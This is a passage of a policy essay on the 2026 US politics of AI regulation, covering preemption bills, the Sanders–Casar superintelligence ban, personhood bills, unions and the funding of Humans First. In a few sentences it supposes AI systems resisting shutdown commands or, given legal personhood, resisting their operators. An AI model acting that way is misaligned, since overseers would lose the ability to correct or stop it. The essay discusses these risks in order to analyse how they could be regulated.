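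Neither camp's allies welcomed the exchange. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that trade unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had already twice refused to restrict the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Only 16 percent of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI.

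The sponsors then split their draft. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the draft passed the House Science Committee in July but had not reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for the most capable models went into a separate FRONTIER Act, which had not yet had a hearing. Obernolte hoped to hold one in November and to combine the bills for a vote in December.

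In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would combine AI rules with the Kids Online Safety Act and a ban on unauthorised copies of people's voices and likenesses, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains. Humanists would like it more than the House draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. That power would go well beyond anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, so it faces the objection that has defeated earlier bills.

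### Whose demands have become law

Humanist demands about children, deception or manipulation have become binding limits on products more readily than loss-of-control demands have. SB 243 sets rules for how a company's chatbot must behave in a conversation, and the EU bans some manipulative systems. Idaho and Utah have also passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

The catastrophic-risk camp can point to laws in three American states and to the EU's duties for the most capable models, which is more than it had two years ago. But the state laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report accidents. The three provisions in the declaration that address only loss of control have made little progress. None of the state or EU laws prohibits superintelligence or self-improving systems. A Californian bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely,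 but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The EU does require a way to interrupt certain "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but that rule applies to sensitive uses, not to the most capable models.

Part of the reason is probably that a grieving parent can testify to a legislature about a harm that has already happened, while a witness warning of extinction has to rely on an argument. The effect on companies also matters, because a company can add a reminder every three hours without slowing its research, but a ban on self-improving systems would stop the work its investors are paying for.

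But the humanists' success is narrow. The laws protect a child in danger much better than an adult who slowly loses his friends or his skills. It is hard to say what a law based on the provision about family and community bonds would forbid when an adult has chosen the chatbot himself and nobody has deceived him.

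## Where the alliance splits

On 15 September 2026 nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly. They included clergy, child safety campaigners, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Bernie Sanders warned that AI could escape human control and eliminate tens of millions of jobs. Steve Bannon spoke next and said "We're not doomers", but he opposed letting technology companies act without restrictions. Both men wanted curbs on AI, but WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes little common ground on what those curbs should be.

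The table lists their demands, as reported by Texas Public Radio, Curi (2026) in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, and Stan (2026) in *Hit the brakes*.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | An immediate pause until there are clear safety rules | A slower pace |
| Superintelligence | A permanent ban | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it, in the 2025 statement he signed |
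| China | A treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | No American chips or AI technology for China |
| Who should act | Congress, by passing a law | The president, by executive action, and a new national regulator |

Their disagreement about China looks the hardest to settle. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, and to send Chinese researchers in American laboratories back to China. The best argument for this order is that opponents of a slowdown nearly always say China would catch up, and American companies could slow down with less fear of that if China had fewer chips.

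Sanders could reply that a superintelligence built in China would be just as dangerous to Americans, and that a shortage of chips would only delay it. Only an agreement could prevent it, and China is unlikely to accept inspections from a government that is trying to cut off its chip supply. But the two men are closer on chips than their speeches suggest. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled eight days later, lists export controls among the ways to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

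### A superintelligence that is proven safe

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and its sponsors' summary mentions no exception for a system that scientists have shown to be safe. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would lift its prohibition once there was scientific consensus and public support. Under the bill, a person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

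The public is also divided. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll, 64 percent of American adults did not want superintelligence developed yet, but they disagreed about whether it should ever be. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent would allow it once developers had shown they could control it.

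If AI were proven to be controllable, someone who fears only loss of control would think that keeping a ban on it denied patients cures for no reason. A humanist would still object that most people would no longer be needed, and no experiment can show whether a society should accept that.

There is also a practical argument for a permanent ban, which even someone hoping for those cures might accept. Companies that stood to earn trillions of dollars would press officials to declare the proof complete, and a mistake might be impossible to correct. But a later Congress could repeal a ban meant to be permanent.

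The bill's definition may cause more trouble than its permanence. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower threshold than outperforming people at essentially everything. A court could find that some models already on sale meet the bill's definition.

### Alignment research and the race

Nobody could prove a superintelligence safe without alignment research. Much of that research takes place inside AI companies, and the allies disagree about whether it makes the race less dangerous or helps keep it going.

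On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, at least 80 scientists, executives and academics signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures, and that its filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center for AI Safety, which signed the statement, also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking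 lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

The signatories did not condemn alignment research itself, but their complaint suggests a case against doing it at such companies. A researcher who makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and her presence reassures politicians that somebody is dealing with the danger. Humanists have a further reason for doubt, because a companion chatbot that always did exactly what its user wanted would be well aligned in the narrow sense but also a more tempting substitute for his friends.

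The case for the research is that AI companies will not stop just because the most worried people leave. Governments need the research too, because the new agency under the Sanders–Casar bill would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and somebody has to know how to find and remove them. Researchers who work inside a company also do not always side with it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team who endorsed the ban.

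Both arguments seem right, each about a different arrangement. The research is most likely to legitimise the race when a company can continue regardless of what its researchers find. It would legitimise the race much less if the law blocked the next training run after a bad result.

Some of the signatories, too, agree for incompatible reasons. They include Nate Soares, who wants nobody to build superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as the accelerationist "Beff Jezos". Both could reject Anthropic's claim to be the safe company, but Verdon is unlikely to want a regulator to slow Anthropic down.

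### AI welfare and AI personhood

Both Republicans and Democrats have proposed banning AI personhood. In Oklahoma, the Republican Cody Maynard proposed a ban because, he said, AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that he also wanted to stop companies from blaming an AI for a car crash or for what a chatbot told a child. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, is introducing a bill with much the same two aims.

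A Missouri bill would go further, declaring AI nonsentient and barring it from owning property, marrying or managing a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions would lead to lawsuits.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the fullest case for refusing AI personhood. Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Erik Hoel writes about consciousness. They distinguish a natural person, who has rights because of what she is, from a juristic person such as a company, which has some rights for convenience. A natural person, they argue, is a lasting subject of experiences. They think today's models are probably not conscious, and that even a conscious swarm of agents would not be one lasting subject.

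Humanists consider legal personhood for AI the more immediate danger. Delaware is exploring a type of company that a single AI agent could run, which would in practice give the agent a company's rights. An AI that could own property and hire lawyers might resist its operators without breaking any law, so people who fear losing control of AI have as much reason to oppose legal personhood as humanists do.

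Heather Alexander, by contrast, argues in AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* that states should not rule out legal personhood for AI yet. The Missouri bill illustrates the risk because it declares AI nonsentient. A legislature can decide who pays for a crash, but not whether a machine is sentient, and a false declaration could make it harder to protect the machine later. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* names AI welfare as one of the neglected problems the movement should take on.

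A state could fund that work and still refuse AI systems property, votes and company offices, much as it can ban cruelty to dogs without making dogs legal persons. The declaration is compatible with this, because it says developers should not design systems that would deserve personhood, which implies that some systems could deserve it. Hoel and Aguirre likewise recommend networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which engineers could not reliably build without studying what makes a system conscious.

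Humanists and people who study AI welfare still disagree about where the research will lead. Some humanists fear that people who learn to pity machines will eventually hand power to them. People who study AI welfare fear that if a society promises never to give machines rights, it will ignore their suffering.

### Work or income

The AFL-CIO, America's largest trade union federation, goes further than *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on work. Its Tech Institute's supplement to the declaration calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and says it must be central to any debate on AI policy. The declaration itself asks only that people share the prosperity AI creates and that decisions about transforming work have democratic support. A country could meet both conditions by voting to automate most jobs and send everyone a generous monthly payment, but money could not satisfy the AFL-CIO's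 demand.

Sanders is a close ally of the unions, but his own case starts with lost income. In *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?* (2025), he cites his staff's estimate that automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. He asks how people without an income would feed their families, and whether a few very rich men should decide how this transformation happens. A large enough payment, under democratic control, would address both concerns.

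Unions can reply that people living on such a payment could not strike if the government cut it, and that money would not replace the pride people take in their trade. But many jobs are dull or harmful, and protecting jobs can hurt the people they serve. If a law protected radiologists' dignity by keeping them reading scans that a machine read better, patients' health would suffer.

The supplement's eight proposals, which include stronger collective bargaining, better training, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research, are milder than its principle. None would forbid employers from automating jobs, though unions could use the extra bargaining power to delay automation or get better terms. The supplement also says that AI does not supersede the knowledge and experience that many jobs require. That may not stay true, but the argument from dignity does not depend on it.

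Free-market conservatives will find even the mild version hard to support. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative policy writer shares nearly all of Sanders's fears, including his fear about jobs. But the writer expects to disagree with him about solutions, believing that sweeping regulation usually does more harm than good.

### Who should lead, and who pays

The allies also distrust each other's backers. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too closely tied to AI companies to stop them, and too willing to let AI decide the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead.

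The movement has financial ties to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main backer of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which pays for much of the work on AI safety, and he also invested in Anthropic. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) expected the company's share sale to bring billions of dollars to effective altruist causes. An organisation that hopes for some of that money has a reason to be lenient towards Anthropic.

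The Center for AI Safety had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy by early 2024, but in November 2026 it announced, under the heading *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had signed the statement against the company. Williams's charge therefore fits some parts of the movement better than others. A humanist-led coalition would still need people who can test whether a model resists shutdown, and many of them have had effective altruist funding.

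Effective altruists have few defenders in either party. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* criticises them from the left for giving billionaires a moral excuse to get richer. On the right, a White House memo accused them of putting shrimp before families, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are strange enough that people can sincerely misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain them better.

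### Humans First

The dispute about money has centred on Humans First, a campaign group publicly represented by two well-known figures, Joe Allen and Amy Kremer. Allen covered transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to go beyond human limits, for Bannon's *War Room* podcast. Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement, helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but did not take part in the attack.

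*The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of how Humans First began. It was published by Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Allen says he began discussing the idea with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First, and the centre lent it money to get started. Humans First launched in March with a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Spitfire News attended a New York town hall that month where three organisers with left-wing backgrounds spoke while Allen sat in a back corner.

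The partnership ended within weeks. In April Humans First became a purely conservative organisation under Kremer, and Allen, who had wanted it to stay nonpartisan, left. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that the left and the right work too differently and do not even use the same words. According to Transformer, conservative attacks on the group's ties to effective altruism also seem to have played a large part in the change.

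Critics on the right call Humans First an "astroturf" group, a rich backers' campaign disguised as a popular one. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, wrote that an authentic movement cannot change its ideology the way a product changes its wrapper. Kremer says that her group has taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. Her last claim is only partly reassuring, because a former Tea Party organiser told Transformer that the centre's staff had asked him who could lead the conservative half and that he had recommended Kremer. By the summer Humans First had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was.

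The critics are therefore right about where the group came from, but they have not shown that the Center for AI Safety or Moskovitz controls it now. Allen had summed up his beliefs as "humans first" by May 2025, before those talks began. His arguments are also humanist. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes a September debate in which he complained that AI was deranging children and making relationships synthetic. At a protest against a data centre in New Jersey, few participants knew much about Humans First beyond its name. The group could answer much of the suspicion by publishing the size of its loan and the names of its donors.

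### Testing messages for whichever fear works

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist and popular online teacher Andrew Ng makes a broader accusation of bad faith against organisations that survey the public to find out which message will turn it against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He reports that a British group's study found that warnings of extinction had largely failed, while messages about warfare, the environment, job losses and harm to children moved people more. He expects a flood of such messages and worries that they will lead to bad laws, as exaggerated fears about nuclear power did.

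Some of the alliance's history supports him. The declaration's preamble leaves out accidental extinction, which fits his complaint. Allen was never convinced that AI would ruin everyone, but according to Transformer, he found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on even if they were exaggerated.

Campaigners at ControlAI did the opposite of what Ng describes. Alfour (2026) recalls in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that people advised the group to talk about "current issues" instead of extinction. It ignored them, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on extinction and superintelligence, and won the support of 112. The finding that warnings about extinction do not persuade people may also be out of date. In polling by David Shor, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64 percent of American voters thought it at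 least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

A campaigner with several real worries may reasonably start with the one her audience shares, so testing messages is not dishonest in itself. Testing becomes manipulative when she does not hold the worry she raises, or hides the aim she cares about most. Megan Garcia and the teachers' union would have worried about children without a survey, so Ng's complaint applies much more to some of the people who built the coalition than to many who joined it.

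### Which disagreements would stop a law

Congress can avoid many of these disputes. A bill on testing need not mention personhood, which the states are already dealing with. A ban on superintelligence that lasted until Congress lifted it would, for now, satisfy people who want a permanent ban, and Congress could still allow a system later if it were proven safe. The dispute over alignment research calls for careful drafting, because a pause would need an exemption for safety work, and companies would try to classify ordinary training as safety work.

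A safety law could fail if the unions insisted that the same bill include stronger bargaining rights for workers, which few Republicans would support. Separate bills would avoid this problem, but the unions would then have less reason to campaign for the safety bill.

Disagreement over China would probably block a pause. Bannon wants to cut China off first, Sanders wants to negotiate, and House Speaker Mike Johnson cites China as his reason to reject any moratorium. Rules on testing, liability and children's chatbots are easier to pass because they would not require companies to pause.

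The allies also have to trust whoever enforces the law. Sanders called President Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", yet his bill would create a cabinet department whose head the president would choose. Spitfire News raises the same problem with child-protection laws, which left-wing supporters would have to let Republican officials enforce. Conservatives similarly fear enforcement under the next Democratic president. Nearly everyone at the New York town hall was worried about mass surveillance, but checking children's ages online could require adults to upload identity documents. Liability laws depend less on trust in officials, since victims can sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

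Despite the split, the two wings have separately asked for nearly the same form of government approval. The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release.

A federal law would need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, on 22 September he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence" and ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Sanders has little chance of changing Trump's mind. Bannon and Kremer may have a better chance, so the left needs them to pass a federal law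 even if it wins many more seats.
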